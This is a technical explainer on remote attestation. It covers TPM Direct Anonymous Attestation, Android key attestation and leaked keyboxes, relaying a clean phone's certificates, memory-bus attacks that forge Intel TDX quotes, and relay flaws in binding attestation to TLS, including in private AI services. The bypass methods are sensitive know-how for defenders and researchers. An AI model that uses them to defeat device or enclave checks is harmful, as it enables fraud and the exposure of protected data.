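Suppose an attacker extracts the secret and its credential from one TPM and puts them in a program on a thousand servers. If every service saw the endorsement key, the services could compare records and quickly find that the same TPM appeared in a thousand places. With DAA and random bases, each proof appears to come from a different genuine machine, so services can't detect the copies, just as they can't track an honest owner.

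| What the PC shows | Who can link its visits to different services | How a thousand copies appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsement key | Any services that compare records | One machine in a thousand places |
| A separate attestation key for each service | The privacy certificate authority | One key at each service, and one TPM to the authority |
| DAA with random bases | Nobody | A thousand machines |
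| DAA with one base per service | Nobody | One very busy machine at each service |

A rogue-key list helps once a secret becomes public, for example when the attacker sells the program and an investigator finds the secret, 12, inside it. The bank computes 2^12, gets 56, and rejects that pseudonym. The game gets 80 from the same entry. If a PC uses random bases, the service must repeat the calculation for every listed secret each time it receives a proof. With a fixed base, it can calculate the forbidden pseudonyms once and store them.

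Publishing a TPM's secret harms the original owner, because anyone who kept old proofs can test them against the secret, identify the ones that TPM made, and link visits that were anonymous at the time. Checking the list also can't detect an attacker who keeps the secret hidden and sells only finished proofs.

Per-service pseudonyms can expose such an attacker. If the thousand servers all open accounts at the bank, the bank sees the pseudonym 56 a thousand times. It might allow five accounts per pseudonym, to leave room for a family that shares a PC. The attacker would then need 200 extracted secrets for a thousand accounts, which would take 400 to 600 hours at faulTPM's two to three hours per machine.

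The limit applies separately at each service. An attacker who opens five accounts at each of 200 services also gets a thousand accounts from a single secret, and the activity doesn't look unusual at any one service. The services can't link the accounts by comparing pseudonyms, because the pseudonyms differ between services.

Changing the base every day would give the owner more privacy, since not even a single service could follow a PC from one day to the next. But the bank's limit would become five accounts a day, so an attacker with one secret could open a thousand in 200 days. A longer period makes copies easier to notice, but it also lets a service follow the owner for longer.

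A service may also want to warn others about a TPM whose secret it doesn't know. Brickell and Jiangtao Li addressed this in 2007 with an extension called Enhanced Privacy ID. The service publishes a proof from the suspected TPM, and every PC must show, without revealing its own secret, that it didn't make that proof. This lets services ban a copied key everywhere without learning whose it was. But each honest PC has to do a separate calculation for every ban, so a list of 10,000 bans adds 10,000 calculations to each attestation. A mistaken ban would also shut an innocent owner out of every service that uses the list.

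## Android phones: leaked attestation keys and borrowed proofs

Android's designers wanted to hide which phone had made a signature, as Direct Anonymous Attestation does for a TPM, but they used a cruder method. Every phone in a large batch got the same attestation key, so a signature could have come from any of them. When one of these keys leaks, modified phones can sign with it too, and their signatures look like those of unmodified phones.

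### What a phone certifies about a key

Android apps keep their keys in a system service called Keystore. On most phones, secure hardware generates the keys, and an app can use a key without ever seeing its private half. Originally, a bank's server had no reliable way to know whether an app's key was in secure hardware or in ordinary software. Key attestation, added in Android 7.0, gives the server a certificate that describes the key and the phone that made it. Le Guevel (2026), in *Bypassing Android Hardware Attestation from the Analyst's Chair*, explains the exchange, which with a bank as the service goes like this:

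1. The bank's server sends the app a random challenge.
2. The app asks Keystore for a new key pair and passes on the challenge.
3. The secure hardware generates the pair and writes a certificate. It contains the public key, the challenge, the rules for using the key, and the state in which the phone started. The hardware signs it with an attestation key that the app can't reach.
4. Keystore returns this certificate with a chain of others. Each one holds the key that signed the one before, and the last is a root certificate that Google publishes.
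5. The app sends the whole chain to the server, which checks it.

The certificate also gives a security level, which shows where the key is kept. "Software" means only Android protects the key. "Trusted environment" means an isolated part of the main processor, which resists remote attacks well and physical attacks moderately. "StrongBox" means a separate chip with its own processor and storage, built to resist both.

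A phone mostly reports a conclusion, whereas a TPM reports hashes for the verifier to judge. When the phone starts, its bootloader checks the operating system against a key, and the secure hardware later includes the result in every certificate.

| Reported boot state | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Verified | The bootloader is locked and started the maker's own system |
| Self-signed | The bootloader is locked, but checked the system against a key the owner installed |
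| Unverified | The bootloader is unlocked and will start any system |
| Failed | The bootloader found no valid system |

People who want full control of their phone, known as root access, usually have to unlock the bootloader, which changes the boot state to "unverified". Nothing they do later inside Android changes it back, because the phone records the state before Android starts. For the same reason, the state doesn't reveal malware that takes over after a clean start.

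A bank that accepts only the "verified" state also turns away people who run an alternative system on a locked phone. The certificate includes a hash of the key used to check the system, so the bank could also accept the keys of particular alternative systems, as Epic does with Linux distributions. Somebody would have to maintain the list of accepted keys.

### Checking the chain

The checks have to run on the bank's server, because a modified phone could make the bank's app accept anything. The server verifies every signature up to Google's root, compares the challenge with the one it sent, and checks the dates, the security level and the boot state. It also looks up each certificate in Google's list of revoked keys.

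Some of the information in the certificate comes from the secure hardware and some from Android. A modified Android can falsify its own part, so the server should read the boot state only from the hardware's part.

Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers about two other ways to fool a server. An attacker can add another certificate to the end of a genuine chain, with a false description of some other key, so the server must trust only the description nearest the root. Phones that launched before Android 7.0 can produce certificates of the same form, signed with a key that is in Android's public source code. Anyone can forge these certificates, and a server that doesn't check the root will accept them.

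Many developers leave the checking to Google's Play Integrity service. According to *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026), Google's software on the phone collects evidence, including hardware evidence where available, and sends it to Google's servers. The servers return a signed and encrypted token with verdicts on the app, the phone and the user. The token contains either a nonce or a hash of the app's request to prevent its reuse for a different action. This makes Google the verifier and the bank the relying party.

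MacDonald and Herwig searched 125,421 app files, downloaded in April 2025, and found no trace of Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet, in about 90% of them. Of 12,847 apps with "bank" in their package names, 321 (2.5%) referred to Play Integrity. Another 1,005 referred only to SafetyNet, which Google had shut down in January 2025. Some banks may have used key attestation directly, which the search did not cover. Still, the owner of a modified phone probably doesn't need a stolen key to use the great majority of apps.

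### How keyboxes leaked

From Android 8.0, manufacturers had to install a batch attestation key from Google in every phone they made, according to *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019). At least 100,000 phones shared each key, so that apps couldn't use it to track an individual phone.

The keys reached phones in packages called keyboxes, which contain the private attestation keys and their certificates. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide for services that check attestations, explains that a copied keybox should be useless. It is usually encrypted so that only one phone's secure hardware can open it, much as a TPM encrypts its key blobs. But manufacturers' development tools often have a test mode that accepts unencrypted keyboxes. If a manufacturer or supplier uses that mode for phones that go on sale, anyone who gains access to a phone's files can copy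 the key. Google forbids this but has no practical way to test for it fully automatically, so it relies partly on audits and manufacturers' assurances.

Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) describes another leak, in which a manufacturer published a firmware update containing the keys needed to decrypt a keybox. Attackers can also look for flaws in the secure hardware itself. Le Guevel notes that researchers have extracted keys from Qualcomm's protected environment and broken the key protection in Samsung's.

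Software on a modified phone can use a leaked keybox to answer in place of the secure hardware. It intercepts the app's request, writes a certificate that gives the boot state as "verified", and signs it with the leaked key. The certificate contains the correct challenge, and its chain ends at Google's root. Any number of phones can do this at once, whatever system they run.

Sharing a batch key also makes leaked copies hard to detect, because a thousand modified phones using the key are hard to tell apart from the 100,000 unmodified phones that already sign with it. Guardsquare suggests watching for mismatches, such as one manufacturer's key on another manufacturer's phone. This will catch careless users, but a modified phone can report a false model.

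A-SIT Plus expects leaked keys to appeal mainly to people who have modified their own phones and want their apps to keep working. It considers the keys a poor tool for spreading malware to the public, because criminals would need a steady supply that Google hadn't revoked, and phishing is cheaper. Licel, which sells detection of leaked keys, is more alarmed. Its *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) describes criminals using leaked keys to get through online identity checks. Both could be right, because someone who opens fraudulent accounts uses their own phones and so needs far fewer keys than someone trying to infect strangers' phones.

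### Revocation and the honest owners

Since September 2019, Google has published all revoked attestation keys in a single list at a fixed web address, but the list protects only services that check it. Each entry marks a key as permanently revoked or temporarily suspended, and can give a reason, such as a compromised key or a software flaw.

Revoking a batch key affects every phone that has it. Suppose 500 modified phones use a leaked key that 100,000 unmodified phones share. A service that rejects the key blocks the unmodified phones too. Their owners can't install a new key themselves. As XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* pointed out, they would need a repair by the manufacturer.

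Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak, but it tends to wait if it can securely give the affected phones new keys. It also considers how many phones the revocation would affect. A leaked key from a very popular phone may therefore stay valid longer than one from a rare phone, which would make it more useful to an attacker.

Nobody seems to have measured how long leaked keys last. Google's "several days" begins when it discovers the leak, and attackers may have had the key for much longer. A-SIT Plus repeats an estimate from people who modify phones that the keyboxes they trade commonly last "days to a couple of weeks" once many people use them. Some sellers advertise keyboxes that will work for months or years, but A-SIT Plus advises scepticism and regards many of these offers as scams. Licel, a vendor, claims that its own product detects abused keyboxes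 an average of two months earlier, presumably compared with Google's revocations. If this is accurate, keys that criminals keep to themselves last much longer than keys traded openly.

Some developers in the modding community have also found a way to let many phones use a leaked key without distributing copies of it. Guardsquare describes modified phones that forward their requests to one remote phone, which holds the leaked keybox and signs for all of them. Google often finds leaked keys by searching public sites, but this arrangement leaves no file there to find. Google can still notice unusual use of the key, and revoking it still works.

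### Remote Key Provisioning

Google's remedy is to stop sending secret keys to factories. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes the replacement, Remote Key Provisioning.

1. In the factory, the phone's secure hardware generates a key pair of its own. The manufacturer records the public half and sends it to Google.
2. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the secure hardware generates a supply of attestation keys. It signs a request for certificates with the private key from step 1.
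3. Google's servers check the signature against the manufacturer's record and return a certificate chain for each attestation key.
4. Keystore gives each app a different attestation key. The phone asks for more when its certificates expire or it runs out of keys.

No private key leaves the phone, so there is no keybox to leak. In 2022 the certificates lasted up to two months. The keys now change every 14 days, according to Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026). An attacker who extracts an attestation key from one phone can use it for about two weeks, and a revocation affects only that phone. Extracting the factory-made private key would be worse, because the attacker could presumably keep requesting certificates until Google blocked the phone.

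The system also lets honest owners recover from a security flaw without the repair that a factory key would have required. If a model has a known flaw, Google can withhold new certificates from phones that still run the faulty software and resume issuing them after an update.

Google now acts as a privacy certificate authority for phones, and two apps on the same phone receive unrelated keys. Bires adds that the server that checks the phone's identity doesn't see the attestation keys, which would keep Google from linking them to the phone. Google also says it keeps no lasting records of what it signs. Outside auditors review the operation, but a phone's owner can't check any of this.

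Adoption has been slow. Remote Key Provisioning has been part of Android since version 12, and Google at first planned to require it in version 13. The Android Open Source Project's *Remote Key Provisioning* describes how version 14 made the feature a module that Google can update separately from the rest of the system. Phones that launch with Android 16 are the first that can't use factory keys at all.

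### The new root certificate

In 2026 Google also changed the root certificate at the end of the chain. The new root began signing on 1 February, and phones with Remote Key Provisioning were to use it exclusively by 10 April. The new root uses elliptic-curve signatures instead of RSA, and Google plans to add a key that can withstand quantum computers. Older phones with factory keys must stay on the old root.

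Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, a guide for administrators, confirms that the April changeover took place. A server that never added the new root now rejects most modern Android phones, while dropping the old root locks out everyone with a factory key. A service has to accept both roots to support both groups, and leaked keyboxes remain a threat to it for as long as it does.

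The change does give services a simple way to tell the two groups apart, because a chain that ends at the old root now almost certainly comes from a factory key. A-SIT Plus thinks it can be reasonable for services that need more assurance to require Remote Key Provisioning. A bank could, for example, show balances on older phones but ask for another form of proof before a customer sends money to a new recipient. This would mostly inconvenience people who keep their phones for a long time.

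### A clean phone answers for a modified one

Analysts at Quarkslab, the security company that published Le Guevel's article in August 2026, modify phones so that they can watch apps run. Apps that check the boot state refuse to work on these phones, so Le Guevel wanted a way around attestation that didn't require a stolen key or an attack on the secure hardware.

For the demonstration, Le Guevel wrote a test app and a server to check it. When the app ran on a modified phone, the server rejected it because the phone's genuine certificate showed that the bootloader was unlocked.

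Le Guevel then had the modified phone pass the server's challenge to a second phone, which was clean and locked. A small app on the second phone requested a key with that challenge from the phone's secure hardware and sent back the certificate chain. The test app sent this chain to the server as if the modified phone had produced it, and the server accepted it.

This is Parno's cuckoo attack, with a second phone in place of a second TPM. The certificate proves that some healthy phone received the challenge, but it doesn't show which phone is talking to the server.

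Remote Key Provisioning can't stop this, because the clean phone legitimately gets new certificates every two weeks. Revocation doesn't help much either, because there is no leaked key to revoke. If Google somehow identified the clean phone and revoked its keys, the attacker could use another phone.

The demonstration depended on Le Guevel's server deliberately ignoring the certificate's record of which app had requested the key, which consists of the app's package name and a hash of its developer's signing certificate. When Le Guevel made the server check both in a separate test, it rejected the relayed chain because a different app on the clean phone had requested the key.

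Android, not the secure hardware, supplies the app's identity, so a modified phone could falsify it. But the hardware's part of the certificate shows that the clean phone runs an unmodified Android, which reports the app's identity correctly, so a service needs to check both. Le Guevel thinks services often skip the app check, though the article gives no count. This version of the relay doesn't work against a bank that performs it.

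### Phones that falsely report a clean start

To get past the app check, an attacker would have to make the bank's real app on a clean phone request a key for the attacker's challenge, then extract the chain from the app. Unmodified Android offers no easy way to do either, and modifying it would change the boot state. Le Guevel considers this infeasible without a leaked key or a flaw in the phone's security.

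Guardsquare reports such a flaw on some phones with MediaTek processors, which lets an attacker alter the start-up code so that the secure hardware records a locked bootloader while the phone runs a modified system. That system can put any app's name in the certificate. The phone can then produce attestations for other phones that don't have the flaw, and its certificate chain will also pass the app check. Several of the affected models use Remote Key Provisioning, so their certificates are fresh.

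Google can refuse new certificates to a model with a known flaw. If an update fixes the flaw, honest owners can install it and carry on. If the flaw is in code that no update can change, Google must either cut off everyone with that model or leave the relay open, which is much the same choice it faced with batch keys.

### What services can add

After checking the chain, a service can also require the app to sign later requests with the attested key. In a relay, the clean phone holds the private half of that key, so it would have to stay online and sign every request. Le Guevel proposes this but hasn't built or tested it, and expects it to slow an attacker down without stopping the relay. As with device-bound browser sessions, the attacker loses access when the device holding the key goes offline, but malware on a customer's own phone could still use the key to sign requests.

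The service could also require a key that works only after the user gives a fingerprint or PIN for each signature. The secure hardware enforces this rule, and the certificate can show that it applies. Somebody would then have to sit by the clean phone and approve every relayed request, which would make a large operation expensive to staff. Honest customers would probably accept this for a payment but not for every page they open.

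Fingerprints are safer than PINs here. On many phones the sensor sends its data straight to isolated hardware, whereas people type PINs into Android itself. Google acknowledges that malware in control of Android can record a PIN and replay it. An attacker's phone that falsely reports a clean start could likewise enter its own PIN with nobody present.

Another option is to limit how many accounts can be opened with attestations from one phone. Under Remote Key Provisioning, a service can recognise an attestation key that its own app has used before, but only until the phone changes the key after 14 days. Suppose a bank allows five new accounts per key. With 26 keys a year, one phone could be used to open 5 × 26 = 130 accounts. If a suitable used phone costs $100, that is about 77 cents per account in the first year. The limit still stops one phone from being used to open thousands of accounts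 in a week, and a sudden run of accounts on one key would give the bank something to investigate.

The limit doesn't work at all for phones with factory keys. If 100,000 phones share a key, the first five customers would use up the allowance for everyone else. An attacker would therefore prefer an old phone, unless the bank asks customers with old phones for other evidence.

None of these measures stops an attacker who buys a hundred clean phones and runs the bank's real app on each. A person or a bot can operate the apps through the screen, and every certificate will be accurate. Play Integrity can warn a service about other apps that capture the screen, but it can't detect a camera that reads the screen and a mechanical finger that taps it.

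## Server enclaves: forged quotes and the attempt to prove location

On a rented server, the customer asks for proof. A hospital that sends patient records to a cloud provider may want to know which program will process them, and to stop the provider's staff from reading them. A TPM can report which software the server started, but anyone who controls the operating system can read the records in the server's memory.

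Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are meant to keep the operating system out. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes how a TEE separates three roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, a company such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data.

### One program instead of the whole machine

Intel's older design, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), isolates part of a program in an enclave. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so customers can run existing software in one without rewriting it. In all three designs, the processor encrypts the protected memory and blocks the host's operating system and hypervisor from reading it.

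A TPM quote describes the host from its first firmware onwards, and the verifier needs expected values for all of it. A TEE's quote describes only the enclave or virtual machine, along with the processor and the version of its security software. The verifier can ignore the provider's boot loader and kernel, because malware there shouldn't be able to reach the protected memory.

A TDX quote contains a measurement of the virtual machine's initial state. It also contains four registers, much like PCRs, that the machine can extend as it starts its kernel and programs, and a 64-byte field that software in the virtual machine fills in, usually with a nonce or the hash of a key. SEV-SNP measures only the launch and has no extendable registers.

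Attestation's narrow scope can mislead a customer. An SGX enclave runs when an ordinary program calls it, and attestation doesn't cover that program. *PRA-TLS* points out that a malicious program can call a genuine enclave and alter its inputs or results without invalidating the enclave's attestation.

### From Intel's certificate to a quote

Intel's attestation for SGX and TDX depends on two small enclaves that Intel itself wrote and signed. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, trace the chain for a TDX virtual machine:

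1. Intel's provisioning enclave derives a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from secrets in the processor. The key depends on the chip and on the version of its security software.
2. Intel issues a certificate for the public half of the PCK. The certificate also contains an identifier for that one processor.
3. Intel's quoting enclave generates an attestation key. The provisioning enclave checks that it is dealing with a genuine quoting enclave on the same machine, and signs for the attestation key with the PCK.
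4. When a customer asks for a quote, the processor reports the virtual machine's measurements to the quoting enclave, which checks the report and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The customer follows the signatures from the quote to the attestation key, from there to the PCK, and from there to Intel's root certificate. Intel also publishes which software versions are current, and a fully patched machine gets the status "UpToDate".

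Customers can run this check themselves with software called DCAP. Intel introduced it for organisations whose servers can't reach the internet or that don't want an outsider making their trust decisions.

A TPM keeps its keys outside main memory, but Intel's two enclaves keep theirs in the server's ordinary memory modules, where only encryption protects them.

### Reading the memory wires

In autumn 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two attacks on that encryption, WireTap and TEE.fail. Both use an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records what passes over the wires.

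In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues had earlier monitored the memory bus to learn which addresses an enclave used. Such a set-up was thought to cost around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, including an outdated logic analyser, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

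| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Designs attacked | SGX | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time on the machine | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* report how much the WireTap attack costs and how long it takes. The 15-minute figure for TEE.fail comes from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs.

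The attacker has to open the server to fit the interposer and also control the operating system, which decides when the enclave runs and which memory module it uses. The server's operator already has both kinds of access, which a burglar would find difficult to get.

The interposer captures only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so if the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same encrypted value crosses the wires both times. Suppose a program works through a secret number two bits at a time and fetches one of four stored values for each pair. An observer has seen those values in encrypted form as 17, 80, 42 and 5, and can't decrypt them. But when 42 crosses the wires again, the observer knows that the program fetched the third value, so the two bits were 10. After 128 such observations, the observer knows all of a 256-bit number.

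The secret number here is k, the random number in an ECDSA signature. Chuang and colleagues could learn all of k from a single signing operation and then compute Intel's private key, whereas TPM-FAIL had to combine partial information about k from many signatures.

SGX on desktop processors had resisted this, because its encryption gave a different result each time the same data was written. That method covered only 512 MB of memory, and Intel wanted up to 1 TB on servers. The server version also dropped the protection against someone altering memory or replaying its old contents. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in processors already sold.

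### What the forged quotes opened

TEE.fail extracted the PCK from a machine with "UpToDate" status, so the owner had no patches left to install. Anyone holding that key could vouch for attestation keys made in ordinary software and use them to sign any SGX or TDX report, on any processor. TEE.fail forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and the quote passed Intel's checks at the highest trust level. As with an extracted TPM key, any number of machines could use the stolen PCK at once.

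Many of the targets were cryptocurrency networks, where users often rely on a TEE instead of trusting whoever runs a server. WireTap used a forged quote to join Secret Network's test network and obtain the seed from which the network derives its secret keys. TEE.fail attacked BuilderNet, which uses TDX while assembling Ethereum blocks. Using an instance that wasn't in live use, it showed that a dishonest operator could read other people's pending transactions and trade ahead of them undetected.

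NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) have their own attestation, which a service that runs AI models privately may combine with a TDX quote. Chuang and colleagues found that they could also deceive this check by presenting a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, which is Parno's cuckoo attack with a GPU in place of a TPM. They then ran a notebook service and a chat front end for a language model without any TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. The GPU attestation was apparently genuine, but nothing reliable tied it to the computer that presented it. The software in the virtual machine should normally provide that tie, but an attacker with a forged TDX quote can replace that software.

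Better protection for Intel's keys wouldn't have been enough to secure Secret Network, which had a market value of $57 million. Every validator on the network keeps the same master key in an enclave. Chuang and colleagues extracted one node's own key directly from its enclave and could then obtain the master key without needing the PCK.

AMD's newest server processors have a feature that hides a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but the encrypted data can still be observed on the wires to memory. The researchers used this to extract signing keys from encryption software running inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. The keys belonged to the customer's program and did not include AMD's attestation key. An SEV-SNP quote can therefore be accurate even while someone is reading the machine's secrets.

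### Out of scope

Both chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the newer Xeon processors that the attack affects and repeats the company's position that physical attacks with an interposer are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position on SEV-SNP and says that AMD plans no mitigations.

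The researchers didn't dispute that the vendors had said so, but objected that many networks admit any machine with a valid quote, wherever it is and whoever owns it. The vendors' guarantee assumes a guarded building, but the quote contains no evidence of one, so a server in a garage can produce the same kind of quote as a server in a data centre.

The danger is fairly small for a hospital that rents directly from a large provider. An attacker would have to get equipment past guards and biometric locks, fit it to a running server and retrieve the data, and several people would probably notice. But the hospital may instead be a customer of a genomics firm that rents the server. Rezabek and colleagues point out that the firm knows where its software runs, while its customers have no cryptographic way to check.

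The WireTap paper advised networks to require permission as well as a quote. Ritual's engineer found that every network that published a response either already had such controls or added them.

### Approved chips and named owners

The simplest repair is for the verifier to accept quotes only from a list of approved processors. Someone who has extracted a processor's PCK can write any measurements into a quote, but can't change the processor's identifier in Intel's certificate for that key. The verifier will therefore reject the forged quote unless the key came from a processor on the list.

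This is the same method as the company's enrolment list, and it may be enough for a company checking its own servers. An outsider has to get the identifiers from someone else, and the other repairs differ mostly in who supplies them and how the outsider can check the supplier's claims.

**Platform Ownership Endorsement.** *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's version. The owner of a server signs a statement that a particular platform, identified by a number in Intel's certificate, belongs to a named owner. The verifier compares that number with the one that came with the quote. It doesn't have to trust the attestation service or any ownership information from the server itself.

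A smaller hosting company could sign these statements as easily as Google could. If the owner resets the platform to its factory state, its identifying number changes and old endorsements stop working, which helps if a key has been stolen. But the scheme covers only SGX and TDX. The first release of the tools, announced by Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, extracts the identifying numbers but doesn't yet produce the signed statements.

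*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) applies the same idea to chips from several makers. An organisation puts a processor's identifier in an X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use, and signs it with its own key. The verifier checks the quote as usual, checks the certificate, and confirms that their processor identifiers match. The organisation can revoke the certificate the day it sells the server, without waiting for the chip maker.

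In Sakurai's prototype, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The prototype worked with SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, and with an emulation of Arm's design, for which no production hardware was available. Sakurai leaves open how organisations would distribute the certificates. Sakurai's design assumes that nobody attacked the processor before the organisation bought it. If a previous owner had extracted the processor's key, and the organisation certified the processor without first resetting the platform, verifiers would accept the previous owner's forgeries. Sakurai's list of future work includes identifiers that owners can reset.

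AMD already offers something similar to cloud providers, though apparently not to other organisations. It can give a registered provider a signing key that ties quotes from SEV-SNP machines to that provider.

**Proof of Cloud** is an alliance of companies that keeps a registry matching processors to physical places. The registry is meant for networks whose members don't trust one another, or whose hosting company won't sign anything. Alliance members visit a machine to confirm where it is, and adding it to the registry takes a majority vote. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, human witnessing was the only part in operation earlier in 2026, and outsiders couldn't yet query the public registry. Sending a person to look at every processor doesn't scale well. A visit also shows only where a machine was that day, so the alliance plans to add continuous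 monitoring.

### Adding a TPM to the enclave

*Proof of Cloud*, by Rezabek and colleagues, presents a protocol called Data Center Execution Assurance, which the alliance has adopted for a later stage. The cloud provider certifies the endorsement keys of TPMs in its own buildings, and the verifier requires a TPM quote along with the TDX quote.

An attacker could run the virtual machine on a server at home and forward the TPM requests to a rented cloud machine. Both quotes would be valid, but they would come from different computers. The protocol counters this in two ways, depending on who controls the host.

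Where the provider runs the host, the virtual machine has a virtual TPM. Some of its registers cover the same boot steps as the registers in the TDX quote, and the verifier compares the two sets. The user has to trust the provider to operate the virtual TPM honestly.

A customer who rents a whole server controls the host software, so the protocol needs stronger evidence. At launch, an Intel feature records measurements of the host software, including the program that acts as the virtual TPM, in the physical TPM. The physical TPM releases the virtual TPM's attestation key only if those measurements are correct, so a host with altered software can't use the key. The protected virtual machine then puts a hash of that key in the 64-byte field of its TDX quote, which links the two quotes.

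The researchers proved that the protocol stops these relays, assuming attackers can't forge hardware signatures. An attacker with a PCK extracted through TEE.fail can forge the TDX half, including the 64-byte field, and then needs only a matching quote from a certified TPM. Getting that quote should still require a cloud server running approved software, so the TPM adds an obstacle, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

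Sakurai objects that a TPM brings its own weaknesses, such as the timing leaks described in TPM-FAIL, and is slow. In tests by Rezabek and colleagues, getting a quote took about 550 milliseconds from a physical TPM and about 300 from a virtual one.

| Repair | What is signed, and by whom | What it stops | Whom the user trusts besides the chip maker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of approved processors | Nothing new: the chip maker's certificate already has the identifier | Forged quotes from unlisted chips | Whoever compiled the list |
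| Platform Ownership Endorsement | Ownership of one Intel platform, by its owner | Forged quotes from chips the owner hasn't endorsed | The owner |
| TEE Anchor | A processor's identifier, by the organisation that manages it | The same, for several makers' chips | The organisation |
| Proof of Cloud | A registry entry for a processor and its place, by the alliance | Forged quotes from unregistered chips | The witnesses and a majority of members |
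| Data Center Execution Assurance | The TPM's key, by the cloud provider, and boot records, by the TPM | A virtual machine in one place with a TPM quote from another | The cloud provider and its TPMs |

### What the large clouds sign

Microsoft's Azure already provides something close to proof of location, because the virtual TPM in each confidential virtual machine has a certificate that chains to an Azure root. The tradeoff is that the TDX launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software instead of the customer's system. Microsoft has published that layer's source code, but customers can't confirm that the running copy matches it.

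Amazon's Nitro system issues one signed document that covers both the measurements and the location, which makes it the easiest to check. But it lacks the kind of memory encryption that Intel and AMD provide, so the customer relies on Amazon throughout.

Google had no such signature for its TDX and SEV-SNP machines when the Ritual engineer wrote. Google publishes the firmware these machines start with, so the engineer could run that firmware in a basement and get a TDX quote that looked like one from Google. Google was reportedly working on a fix.

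A signature of this kind protects a customer better against outsiders who tamper with the hardware than against the provider. The engineer describes an attack in which the host passes the virtual machine a configuration table containing code, which the virtual machine's kernel then runs with access to the machine's private memory. An insider could try this without touching the hardware. Governments can also order a provider to cooperate and to keep the order secret.

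### A genuine quote on the wrong connection

None of these repairs prevents an attacker from relaying a genuine quote from an approved machine. Suppose the hospital connects to an attacker's server, thinking it is the genomics firm's. The attacker relays a quote from the firm's real server, which has an approved processor. If the quote isn't tied to the connection, the hospital accepts it and sends the records to the attacker. The attacker can then pass them on to the real server and return the correct results, so that nothing seems wrong.

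Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that checking the website's certificate as well as the attestation isn't enough, because both can be valid and still belong to different computers. This can happen by design, since many services decrypt traffic at a gateway before it reaches the enclave. Such services need a second layer of encryption that ends inside the protected machine.

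*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) described an early solution, called RA-TLS, which ties the quote to the server's key. TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and a TLS server proves its identity with a private key. In RA-TLS, the enclave generates the key pair, includes a hash of the public key in its quote, and puts the quote in its certificate. An attacker can copy the certificate but can't complete the connection without the private key. RA-TLS also worked with existing TLS software, which helped its adoption.

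The protection lasts as long as the private key stays in the enclave. Some services give the same key to several servers or load it from outside after start-up. Anyone who gets a copy can use it with a genuine quote from the enclave.

### Seven bindings that failed

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, modelled seven ways of tying a quote to a TLS connection during the handshake, the stage when the two sides set up the connection. The methods put different values in the quote: a nonce from the client, the server's public key, a value computed from the client's opening message, or some combination. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol for attacks, and found that none of the seven methods prevented relays.

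A key exchange with small numbers shows why a nonce was not enough. Each side picks a secret number and sends the remainder when 2 to that power is divided by 101. It then raises the number it receives to its own secret power and again takes the remainder. The hospital picks 5 and the attacker picks 9, so the attacker sends 7, and both get 41. On the other connection, the attacker picks 3 and the real server picks 7, so the server sends 27, and both get 89. The attacker can pass a nonce unchanged from one connection to the other, but a value the server computed from 89 would look wrong to the hospital, which expects one computed from 41.

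In a real connection, the client and server derive several keys from that shared number, and Sardar and colleagues argue that the quote has to match the key that encrypts the client's data. The two sides can compute that key only near the end of the handshake, after the server has sent proof of its identity. A quote made earlier describes a server whose identity the client hasn't yet confirmed.

An attacker can forward a quote that contains only a nonce, but if the quote contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* describes this harder attack on Cocos AI, a system for running AI privately on Intel and AMD servers. The vulnerability affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2.

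Other products had the same weakness. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* names Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) says that the people who found the flaw first told a vendor in October 2025, and that it became public in February 2026. In July, an industry group archived its vulnerable demonstration code, a proposed internet standard's authors withdrew it, and Edgeless Systems published a warning.

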